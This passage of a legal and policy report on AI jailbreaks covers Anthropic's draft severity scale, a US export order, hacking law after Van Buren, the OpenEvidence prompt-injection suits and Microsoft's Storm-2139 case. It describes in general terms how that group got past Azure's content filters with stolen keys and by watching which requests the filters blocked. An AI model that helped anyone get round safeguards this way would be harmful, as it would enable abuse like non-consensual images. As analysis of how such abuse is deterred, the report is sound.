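Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. It began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

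Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain**, the attacker's advantage over existing tools, gets the top score of 4 for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if the output is unreliable and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. If it works on only a single vulnerability, it scores zero.
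- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores higher than one that needs many skilled attempts.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

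The assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level:

initial level = band(G + B + W + D), except that the level is 0 whenever G = 0

Here G is capability gain, B is breadth, W is ease of weaponization and D is discoverability. "Band" is a table that assigns each range of totals to a level. Assessors can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

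They need this power because adding the scores can make dangerous jailbreaks look mild. A secret technique that exposes one catastrophic flaw might score 4 for capability gain and nothing for breadth or discoverability. Anthropic lists such a case among the reasons for raising a level, along with jailbreaks that nobody can fix soon and those that become worse when combined with other known problems.

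Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A standard example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a severe vulnerability in Log4j, software that a huge number of programs used to record their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines cases in which someone jailbreaks a model at different times to find the flaw.

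Suppose first that it is December 2021 and no other tool can find Log4Shell. The capability gain is large, because the attacker learns something they could not have learned otherwise. The breadth score is zero if the technique finds only Log4Shell, and higher if it also finds other flaws. The other two scores depend on how much work the jailbreak takes and how many people know about it. Even if breadth and these two scores are all low, assessors could raise the final level, because this would be a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in very widely used software.

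Now suppose the same jailbreak happens today. Every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains no capability and the scoring stops there. The jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if it is public and works on the first try.

The same reasoning applies to "fix this code". The technique is easy to use, and anyone could find it once Moussouris and the press had described it, so it would score high on those two axes. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain is zero and so is the level. If officials are right that the technique unlocked a dangerous ability, the level could be high. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have shown both sides what to test.

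It would also have left open which code to test. Weaker models matched Fable 5 on known and planted flaws, so assessors who looked only at the answers in the report could justify a zero. Assessors would also have to try the technique on harder code to learn what it could do.

Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools also means that scores fall as other models improve. A jailbreak rated critical in June could be rated informational by December if an open-weight model catches up. The lower score is useful for deciding how urgently to fix one provider's model, since the fix wouldn't keep much from attackers by then, but it doesn't mean the public is any safer.

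### Who should do the scoring

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws. The government has since moved away from this because a score is a poor guide to whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what depends on the affected system. The CJS scale leaves out similar information. The same jailbreak matters far more on a model that can make changes to a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot.

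The article also objects to companies maintaining the scale that others use to judge their models. It argues for an independent body instead and suggests OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project. A company has an obvious interest in a low score, and it would be measuring capability gain, the most important axis, on its own product.

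The CNAS paper, published on 26 June while Fable 5 was still offline, proposes four axes for the government to use. They partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Nearest axis on the CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth, but within cybersecurity only |
| Depth | Whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself | None |
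| Unlocks | How dangerous the answers are, and whether people could get them elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer helps much less in a cyberattack than one that keeps working while the model carries out a task with hundreds of steps. The CJS scale would capture this difference only indirectly, through capability gain or ease of weaponization.

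CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA, not the provider, to handle reports by reproducing each jailbreak, trying variations, testing it on models from several companies and then rating it. If officials had done this before 12 June, they would have known whether weaker models could produce the same answers. CNAS also recommends monthly meetings with providers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

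The response would then depend on the rating. From mildest to strongest, the options would be to patch the jailbreak, overhaul the safeguards, limit access to people whose identity the provider has verified, and cut off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their security. In June, the government went almost straight to the strongest option.

Neither proposal had become a standard by late November 2026. Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft, and no revised version or formal adoption by another company or a government had come to light. Providers still dispute how severe outside testers' findings are and decide for themselves when to fix them, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

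### What the order achieved and what it cost

The order led Anthropic to block the technique within three weeks, which it had initially declined to do. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended existing cooperation, and Anthropic had its own reasons to want good relations with the government, so the order was not the only cause.

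The order mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's customers lost its best model for more than two weeks, and organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect important software lost it for at least two. Users then returned to a model that blocked more of their ordinary coding requests. Anyone who wanted to find the flaws described in Amazon's report could have used one of the other models Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights are beyond the reach of any US order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described the order as a blunt instrument that officials had deployed in haste.

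Its legal basis was uncertain too. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad prompts a model and gets a reply. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and only the answer crosses the border. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI services. He thought it might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

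The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to question what looked like a significant new use of export controls. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees those controls, confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order did little to discourage jailbreaking. It threatened Anthropic with penalties but changed nothing for people who jailbreak models. It may even have given a new motive to those who wanted to hurt a provider, by showing that reporting a narrow jailbreak to the right official could get the provider's best product taken off the market.

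## Van Buren v. United States: does hacking law cover a forbidden prompt?

The June 2026 order restricted a provider. To punish someone who typed a forbidden prompt, a US prosecutor would probably turn first to the CFAA, the main federal hacking law. The biggest obstacle would be Van Buren, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about a police officer who misused a database.

### The sergeant and the licence plate

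Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took the recording to the sheriff's office. As part of an FBI sting, Albo then offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate in a law enforcement database, supposedly to check that she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login. His department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes, so he knew he was breaking its rules. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

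In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to people who access a computer "without authorization" or "exceed authorized access". Van Buren had permission to use the database, so the case depended on the second phrase. The Act defines it as using authorized access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain".

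The government argued that "so" covered the circumstances of the search, which meant that Van Buren was entitled to the record for police work but not for cash. The majority held that "so" referred only to the method already mentioned in the definition, using a computer that one is authorised to access. In the opinion's example, an employee who is allowed into Folder Y can take information from it for a forbidden purpose, such as applying for a job with a competitor, without violating the CFAA. The employee would violate it by taking information from Folder X, which is off limits.

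The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". People either can or can't enter a computer, and either can or can't enter a particular area inside it, such as a file, folder or database. If they are allowed in, a bad motive doesn't make their access unauthorized. The majority noted that the 1984 version of the law mentioned the purpose of a person's access and that Congress later removed the reference. It also warned that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to send a personal email from a work computer, and that guilt could depend on whether an employer phrased a rule as a limit on use or a limit on access.

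In a dissent joined by two other justices, Justice Thomas relied on property law, where permission to use someone else's property depends on the circumstances. On that view, a chatbot user who broke the usage policy could easily be exceeding their permission.

In a footnote, the majority left open whether only technological limits can close a gate, or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. A provider could therefore still argue that its terms close off part of its service, as long as it does not rely on the user's motive alone.

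### Three users

A subscriber who logs in to a chatbot with her own account and gets it to write ransomware by disguising the request is in much the same position as Van Buren. Like him, she has used valid credentials on a system she was allowed to use, for a purpose its owner had forbidden. But both sides agreed that Van Buren was entitled to see licence-plate records for police work, whereas the provider doesn't want any subscriber to have ransomware. That difference would help the prosecutor only if he could show that forbidden answers are a closed area of the computer, like Folder X.

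The case against a user is stronger if the provider closes his account and tells him he is banned, and he then returns under a new name and email address, because the provider has withdrawn his permission to enter at all. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the main precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures reached Facebook through logins that Facebook's users had shared with it, and it carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that access after the letter was unauthorised. The court said that getting round a blocked internet address would not by itself make access unauthorised, because a blocked visitor may not realise that the site has withdrawn permission.

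The banned user still has a defence. *Power Ventures* was decided before *Van Buren*, and the provider's own sign-up page gave him a working new account. If only technological gates count, he can say that the page lets in anyone with an email address. But if a notice or a contract can also close a gate, an explicit ban is about as clear an example as there could be. Judges might hesitate to convict him just for using a false name, since the Supreme Court listed using a pseudonym on Facebook among the things the government's reading would have criminalised. A provider that checks identity documents would have a better case, because he would have to defeat a check meant to keep him out. A service that needs no login would have a weaker case, because the Ninth Circuit reasoned in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that the public parts of a website have no gates to raise or lower.

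The third user logs in with someone else's password or access key. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139 involves stolen credentials of this kind. The gate is down for this user, and he gets through only by passing as someone else. The Supreme Court said its test fits the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords, which concerns whether a person's credentials allow access. He may violate the CFAA even if the account holder consents. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former employee whose associates used a current employee's login after the company had withdrawn their own access.

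The prompt matters most in the case against the subscriber, which depends entirely on what she typed. The case against the banned user depends mainly on whether he was allowed back in, and the person with the stolen password could be guilty even if his prompt was harmless.

### Is a refusal a gate?

A prosecutor could reply that the subscriber did meet a closed gate. The model refuses plain requests for ransomware, classifiers also check for them, and she got her answer only by defeating both. This argument might become stronger if the Supreme Court decided that only technological limits count, because a classifier, unlike a usage policy, is made of code.

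State law offers some support for applying hacking law to a forbidden prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed a claim under California's computer-access statute to proceed. The plaintiff alleged that a competitor acted "without permission" by bypassing technical measures. But the case was about scraping, the automated copying of a website's data, and the judge decided only that the allegations, if true, would support the claim.

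*Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes a New York copyright decision about robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages. The judge held that ignoring the file does not break anti-circumvention law, because the file works like a "keep off the grass" sign and not like a lock. A usage policy is also like a sign. A refusal is closer to a lock because it withholds the answer, and an output classifier that cuts off a reply is closer still.

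The prosecutor also has to show that the gate closed something off, which is difficult here. Under *Van Buren*, that must be an area of the computer that the subscriber entered without permission, or information inside it that was closed to her. Permitted and forbidden requests go to the same model, and the same weights produce both kinds of reply. The model wrote the ransomware after she asked for it, so there was no existing file behind the classifier. The prosecutor might say that the reply became information in the computer as soon as the model generated it, or that the necessary knowledge was in the weights all along. A court could accept either argument, but both would stretch a test that the Supreme Court built around files, folders and databases.

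It would also be strange for a person's legal authority to depend on a model's refusals, because they are erratic. In the Best-of-N experiments, prompts that had worked once usually failed when the researchers sent them again. If a model refuses four times and answers on the fifth, it is unclear whether the user broke in or the gate was open. A programmer who asked Fable 5 to "fix this code" would not have known there was a gate.

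The prosecutor would have a stronger case if the provider reserved some abilities for approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 to get the kind of hacking help Mythos 5 gives has obtained something Anthropic keeps from the public, which looks more like Folder X. But this user got a similar answer from a service that was open to them, without entering the Mythos 5 service.

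A prompt that extracts stored information is a much easier case. Suppose a company connects a chatbot to its personnel records and sets it up to show employees only their own. An employee who tricks it into revealing a colleague's salary has obtained a record that was closed to them. The Supreme Court used restricted personnel files as an example of what the CFAA protects. The same reasoning could apply to another customer's conversations, and perhaps to the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney therefore examine each type of attack separately instead of asking whether hostile prompting as a whole is illegal.

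The CFAA's damage offences don't fit an ordinary jailbreak any better. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. After someone jailbreaks a closed model, it works just as it did before.

### The wider British offence

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits a jailbreak more easily than the US statute does. A person commits the offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if that access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The prosecution does not have to show that the person obtained anything. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

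"Access" here includes using a program, so the prosecution would not need to show that the refusal protected a secret file. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it. A prosecutor could argue that the provider consents to ordinary questions but not to requests for ransomware.

British courts have dealt with a case very like Van Buren's. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers obtained car registration details from the police computer for private reasons, and the High Court held that this was not unauthorised access. Two years later the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected much of that reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who was allowed to view the customer accounts assigned to her but had looked at others. The Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend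 to other data of the same sort.

That ruling concerned particular records that the employee was not supposed to open, so it does not settle whether asking a permitted program a forbidden question is a different "kind" of access. The knowledge requirement would protect a user who reached a forbidden answer by accident, but someone who kept rewording a request after clear refusals would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

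### Lawsuits over prompts

No American court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak prompt by itself violates the CFAA. In the closest cases, OpenEvidence, a company that runs an AI service for doctors, sued three competitors in 2025. None of the cases reached a judgment on the question.

OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to steal trade secrets and build a copycat product. The complaint used that term for prompts that the attacker typed directly, which is closer to jailbreaking than to hiding instructions in a web page. Pathway argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (Kaufman Borgeest & Ryan, 2025) that the CFAA does not cover public websites and that it had not obtained any "computer information". These are the objections one would expect after *Van Buren*. Pathway also accused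 OpenEvidence of creating accounts on Pathway's service under false pretences, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*.

The court never had to choose between them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence withdrew the complaint in October 2025, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, a larger competitor that OpenEvidence was also suing. About a week later, OpenEvidence told another court that it had settled with the third competitor, Veracity Health. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) describes that suit as a dispute over breaking the terms of service to get access and information.

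The Doximity case went furthest. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's executives and staff had posed as doctors, using the identification numbers the US government assigns to healthcare providers, and had tried to extract confidential information from the chatbot. Doximity denied the allegations and countersued. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claim but kept its claims under the CFAA and for breach of contract. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to proceed, according to 何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*.

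A ruling at that stage normally means only that the claims would be legally sufficient if the allegations were true. The allegations combined hostile prompts with false identities, so the CFAA claim could have survived because of the false identities Doximity's staff used to get in. Even that was disputable, because anyone can look up a doctor's identification number in a public register, so asking for one is a rather weak barrier. The companies settled in October 2026 while still exchanging evidence, ending what Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, called a contentious battle.

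A more authoritative ruling in 2026 dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser could shop on Amazon on a customer's behalf, and Amazon objected. In March a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon's refusal probably outweighed its customers' consent. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated her order, holding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

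Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that no court had decided this question before and that the holding was limited to the facts presented. The holding does not address whether a forbidden prompt is unauthorised. But if other courts follow it, a company that supplies a tool for sending jailbreak prompts could argue that its customers, not the company, accessed the model. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service than on hacking law.

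### What the contract can do

Henderson and Lemley doubt that those terms will help much. They argue that a provider probably has no copyright in its model's replies, and some providers assign whatever rights they have to the user. The weights may not qualify for copyright either, because a court could see them as purely functional. This matters most for open-weight models. A copyright licence permits copying that the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people who download them need no such permission, and the conditions attached to it lose most of their force. Henderson and Lemley compare these restrictions to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use the words they look up.

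They also think it significant that companies have not brought the obvious test cases. Open image generators almost always have terms that forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, and many people use them to make such images anyway. The companies can afford lawyers, and some lawyers would probably take these cases for free. Yet as of 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a model's developer, had sued the operators of websites that misused open models in this way.

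The ownership argument is much weaker when someone jailbreaks a closed model. Henderson and Lemley themselves say that providers sell access to the computing power that generates replies. A provider doesn't need a copyright to set conditions on who uses its servers, just as a gym doesn't need one to expel a member who breaks its rules.

Events since 2024 have weakened their other point. OpenEvidence went to court over its terms, and its contract claim against Doximity was among the claims Judge Stearns allowed to proceed. But OpenEvidence was suing known companies it accused of stealing valuable commercial information, and few people who jailbreak a chatbot at home would be worth suing.

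A provider can usually get some benefit from its terms without suing. It can warn the user or restrict or close the account, and the terms make it harder for the user to complain. If the user comes back, a formal letter withdrawing permission is easy to send and, under *Power Ventures*, strengthens a later hacking claim. But a banned user can often open another account or switch to another company's model.

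Contract damages are harder to get because they normally compensate the provider for its own loss, and a single forbidden answer uses very little computing. If the user turns the answer into ransomware, most of the harm falls on the victims, who are not parties to the contract. The terms could set a fixed payment for each breach, but US courts generally refuse to enforce such a clause if the amount is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

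The provider's largest expense may be staff time spent investigating. The CFAA lets victims sue, but usually only if they can show at least $5,000 of loss in a year, and courts disagree about what counts. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* traces the dispute to *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court said that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm. Some district courts then counted the cost of an investigation only if it related to such harm. Others accepted any investigation that cost $5,000, and in *Moxie v. Nielsen* the Tenth Circuit also took a broader view. That view would help a provider reach the threshold, but the provider would still have to prove that the access was unauthorised.

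An injunction, a court order telling the user to stay away, is probably more useful than damages. Someone who ignores it can be fined or jailed for contempt of court, so a court can now enforce what was only a private rule. But the order binds only the people it covers, and the provider has to identify them to enforce it. A provider can sue unidentified defendants and ask the court for permission to demand records from internet companies, but it is unlikely to spend the time and money on one person who got one forbidden answer.

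## Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139: reaching people who bypass safeguards

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia, although it could identify them only by the websites and software they used. It accused them of breaking into its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models, and of making thousands of images that Microsoft's rules forbid. Some were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

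Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Nearly all public information about it comes from Microsoft, which had an interest in winning its lawsuit, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

### Builders, suppliers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides Storm-2139 into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who adapted them and supplied them to others, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. These roles overlapped, and Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February, treats creators and providers as a single group.

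The scheme depended on stolen access keys. A key is a long random string that a customer's software sends with each request, and the service treats anyone who sends a valid key as that customer. The stolen keys belonged to several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and the group used up credit the customers had paid for. In its public posts, Microsoft said members had collected keys that were exposed on public websites, but in court it said it did not know exactly how they had obtained all of them.

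The group's software let users request images through a simple form, without writing code. A relay server then passed each request to Microsoft with a stolen key attached.

Microsoft's service uses classifiers to check prompts and images, and it rewrites some prompts to make them safer. Storm-2139's software tried to prevent the rewriting and showed users when a filter had blocked a request. Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to get past the safeguards. So Storm-2139 jailbroke the service, but through accounts it had no right to use.

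Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) reports that the original lawsuit described three people who built the infrastructure and seven who used it. By February, Microsoft was accusing six people of building or supplying the tools. It was also suing seven users, including three who had got into the service but did not appear to have made anything that broke its terms. The other four had made prohibited images.

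### Seven claims, none based on prompting alone

The table sets out the claims in the amended complaint. "Suppliers" includes the people who built the tools.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Main basis | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CFAA) | Entering its computers without authorisation | Stolen access | Most suppliers, all seven users |
| Bypassing a lock on copyrighted work | Using stolen keys, and getting round filters, to reach its software | Stolen access, plus the filters | Most suppliers, all seven users |
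| Trafficking in bypass tools | Supplying tools and services for that purpose | Tools | All suppliers |
| Trademark | Making or distributing images with Microsoft's mark in their hidden data | Labels on the images | Most suppliers, four users |
| Racketeering | Running an organisation that repeatedly committed fraud | Stolen access | All suppliers, four users |
| Trespass to chattels | Using its computers without permission | Stolen access | Most suppliers, all seven users |
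| Interference with contracts | Using up credit that its customers had bought | Stolen access | Most suppliers, all seven users |

The three users who generated no forbidden content still face four claims because of the stolen keys. Nobody faces a claim for sending a forbidden prompt from their own account. One supplier, Ricky Yuen, faces only the trafficking and racketeering claims. Microsoft alleges that he adapted the relay to work with Google's cloud service and what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

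Even the hacking claim has a possible weakness, which a defendant who appeared in court to contest the case could raise. Microsoft relies on a clause of the CFAA that requires both damage and loss. It counts as loss months of work by its staff and outside lawyers and the value of the services taken. The CFAA defines damage as the impairment of data or a system, and Microsoft does not identify any that the group impaired.

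Microsoft's claim that the group bypassed a lock contains the allegation closest to prompting. Microsoft argues that its filters are themselves creative works protected by copyright, and that by getting around them the group reached parts of the software it would otherwise have been denied. If a court accepted this, the same argument might apply to a subscriber who jailbreaks the service with her own key.

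But a court could decide this claim on the stolen keys without considering the filters. It is also unclear which copyrighted work someone reaches by obtaining a forbidden picture. Microsoft seeks between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing the lock. For 2,500 acts, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and Microsoft seeks the same again for trafficking.

Microsoft's trademark claim depends on a safeguard in Azure, which attaches hidden data to each image to show that AI made it. The data includes Microsoft's trademark, so Microsoft argues that people could think the company was connected with the group's images. This argument works only for images that kept the data, and Microsoft also alleges that the group's system could remove it. A member who removed the data would therefore be safer from this claim than one who left it in.

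Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract, although it spent several pages describing its terms, which forbid customers to work around technical limits. This is probably because the defendants used other people's accounts and had never agreed to those terms themselves. A later case, described in Internet Cases' *Computer Crime* (2026), supports this reading. Microsoft did claim breach of contract there, against two defendants who allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent business accounts to get certificates that make malware look like trusted software.

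None of the seven claims belongs to the celebrities in the images. Microsoft featured the images prominently when it announced the case, but its legal arguments are mostly about its own computers, software, trademark and customers.

### How Microsoft found them

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited images. The company stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, except for customers it has allowed to turn off this monitoring.

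Such records alone would point to the customer whose key the group had stolen. In its annual report on digital threats, Microsoft (2025) says its investigators went beyond these records by using tools that trace an image's origin and searching public information. They could also follow infrastructure, including websites, code repositories and a rented Amazon server in Virginia where the relay saved copies of the images.

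Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, which ended the group's use of them by about September 2024. The lawsuit came three months later, so it was mainly useful for finding the people involved and disrupting whatever they did next.

The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to itself. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Steven Masada, a lawyer at Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the company hoped the seizure would help it gather evidence about the people involved, learn how they made money and find more of their infrastructure. Microsoft says it got the names in the amended complaint from its investigation and from discovery, the process by which a court lets one side demand information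 from others.

The group's reaction also helped. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, people on the group's channels began guessing who the unnamed defendants were. One person joked that a member known as "Fiz" had left his first name on code-sharing sites, and someone posted a link to a LinkedIn profile. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a message about a chat server that allegedly offered Azure access for more than $100. The sender claimed that the people Microsoft was already suing "don't even sell anything" and that the sellers on this server were the real business. People trying to shift blame are unreliable witnesses, but Microsoft says informants helped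 its investigation.

Microsoft presented all this as proof of a powerful deterrent. The messages show that members were frightened in January 2025, but not that they stopped. Some of them include accusations that other people were still selling access.

### Suing people abroad

The amended complaint named four people and listed where each appeared to live: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. A fifth supplier, whom Microsoft did not name, appeared to live in Austria. The three users who had not made any forbidden content appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

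A Virginia court does not automatically have power over such people. Microsoft argued that they had chosen to do business in Virginia by using web addresses ending in ".org" and ".net", because the organisations that run the registries for those addresses are based there. If that were enough, Virginia's courts would have power over an enormous number of foreign website owners. Microsoft also relied on the Amazon server and on a federal rule that can give a court power over a foreign defendant who has enough contact with the United States as a whole.

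Courts can act against a website much more easily than against its owner. A US court can order an American registry to hand over a web address even if the owner lives in Iran and never replies.

A lawsuit can also proceed against people whom nobody has identified. In an unrelated malware case, documented in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the court let Microsoft notify five unnamed defendants electronically, including through a public web page. If they did not answer within 21 days, the court could rule for Microsoft by default judgment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, which is hearing the Storm-2139 case, granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unnamed defendants in its *Order* (2021).

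Enforcing an order against someone abroad is harder. The law firm Cahill (2024) represented Microsoft against three people in Vietnam who had used bots to create hundreds of millions of fraudulent email accounts. The defendants violated the court's first injunction, so Microsoft had to seek a supplementary one.

The Storm-2139 lawsuit leaves out the people whom US authorities could reach most easily. Microsoft identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida but did not name either. It dropped its claims against the Illinois defendant because a civil case might have complicated a criminal one, but it kept the right to refile them.

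In March 2025, Microsoft sent what it called extensive criminal referrals to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. No arrest, criminal charge or final judgment has become public since. Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists no news coverage after January 2025. Microsoft includes the group, under the name FizzDogg, in a list of its past operations but gives no outcome. It says there that disrupting cybercrime is "often continuous".

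Microsoft used the lawsuit to take over a website and name suspects. It is unknown whether anyone has paid damages or gone to prison as a result.

### One person with an ordinary account

If a paying Azure customer made one of the same images by rewording a prompt until it got through, she would be much easier to find than Storm-2139. Azure customers have to give their name, location and contact details, and Microsoft would also have her recent prompts unless she had permission to switch monitoring off.

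Microsoft would have far less to sue her for. She has not stolen a key or used up anyone else's credit, so the claims for racketeering and interference with contracts would fail. The hacking and trespass claims would be harder to make because Microsoft gave her access. She supplies no tools and has no website for a court to seize. Microsoft's main claim against her would be for breach of contract, which it did not bring against Storm-2139.

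A lawsuit against one customer would also stop only that person, whereas shutting down a supplier can cut off all of its customers at once. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has worked on cases like this since 2008, and the investigation of Storm-2139 still took months. Microsoft usually emails a customer about confirmed abuse and gives them a chance to explain or fix it.

A harder case would be a business that sells jailbreak prompts, or software for sending them, to people who use their own accounts. Like Storm-2139, it would have a website, payment records and customers who might inform on it, so a provider could probably find it and would have good reason to try. But without stolen keys, a claim for trafficking in bypass tools would depend on whether a content filter by itself counts as a lock on a copyrighted work, and the Storm-2139 case has produced no known ruling on that.

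## The Alien Chat prosecution in Shanghai: punishing the output

Microsoft's claims against Storm-2139 were mostly about stolen keys and its own computers. A prosecutor can instead focus on what the model produced. If the output is itself illegal, how somebody got the model to write it matters much less.

Chinese courts took this approach with Alien Chat, a companion app whose customers paid to talk to AI characters, often about sex. On 3 December 2026, a Shanghai appeal court upheld the prison sentences of the two people who developed and ran it, one for four years and the other for 18 months. This was China's first conviction of an AI service provider over pornography, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026).

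### The app and the charge

Most reports call the two developers by the pseudonyms Wang and Li. They started work in May 2023 and put the app on sale a month later. Alien Chat used language models run by foreign companies rather than one the developers had trained. It sent these models users' messages along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Police arrested both developers in April 2024 after a user reported the app.

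By then Alien Chat had about 116,000 registered users, some 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000). The Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) gives the main evidence about the content. Police took a random sample of 150 paying users and had 12,495 segments of their chats examined. The examiners classed 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users.

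Article 363 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who makes, copies, publishes, sells or disseminates obscene material for profit. It does not mention AI or safeguards. The five acts are alternative forms of a single offence and carry the same penalties, which are up to three years in prison in ordinary cases and three to ten years in serious ones.

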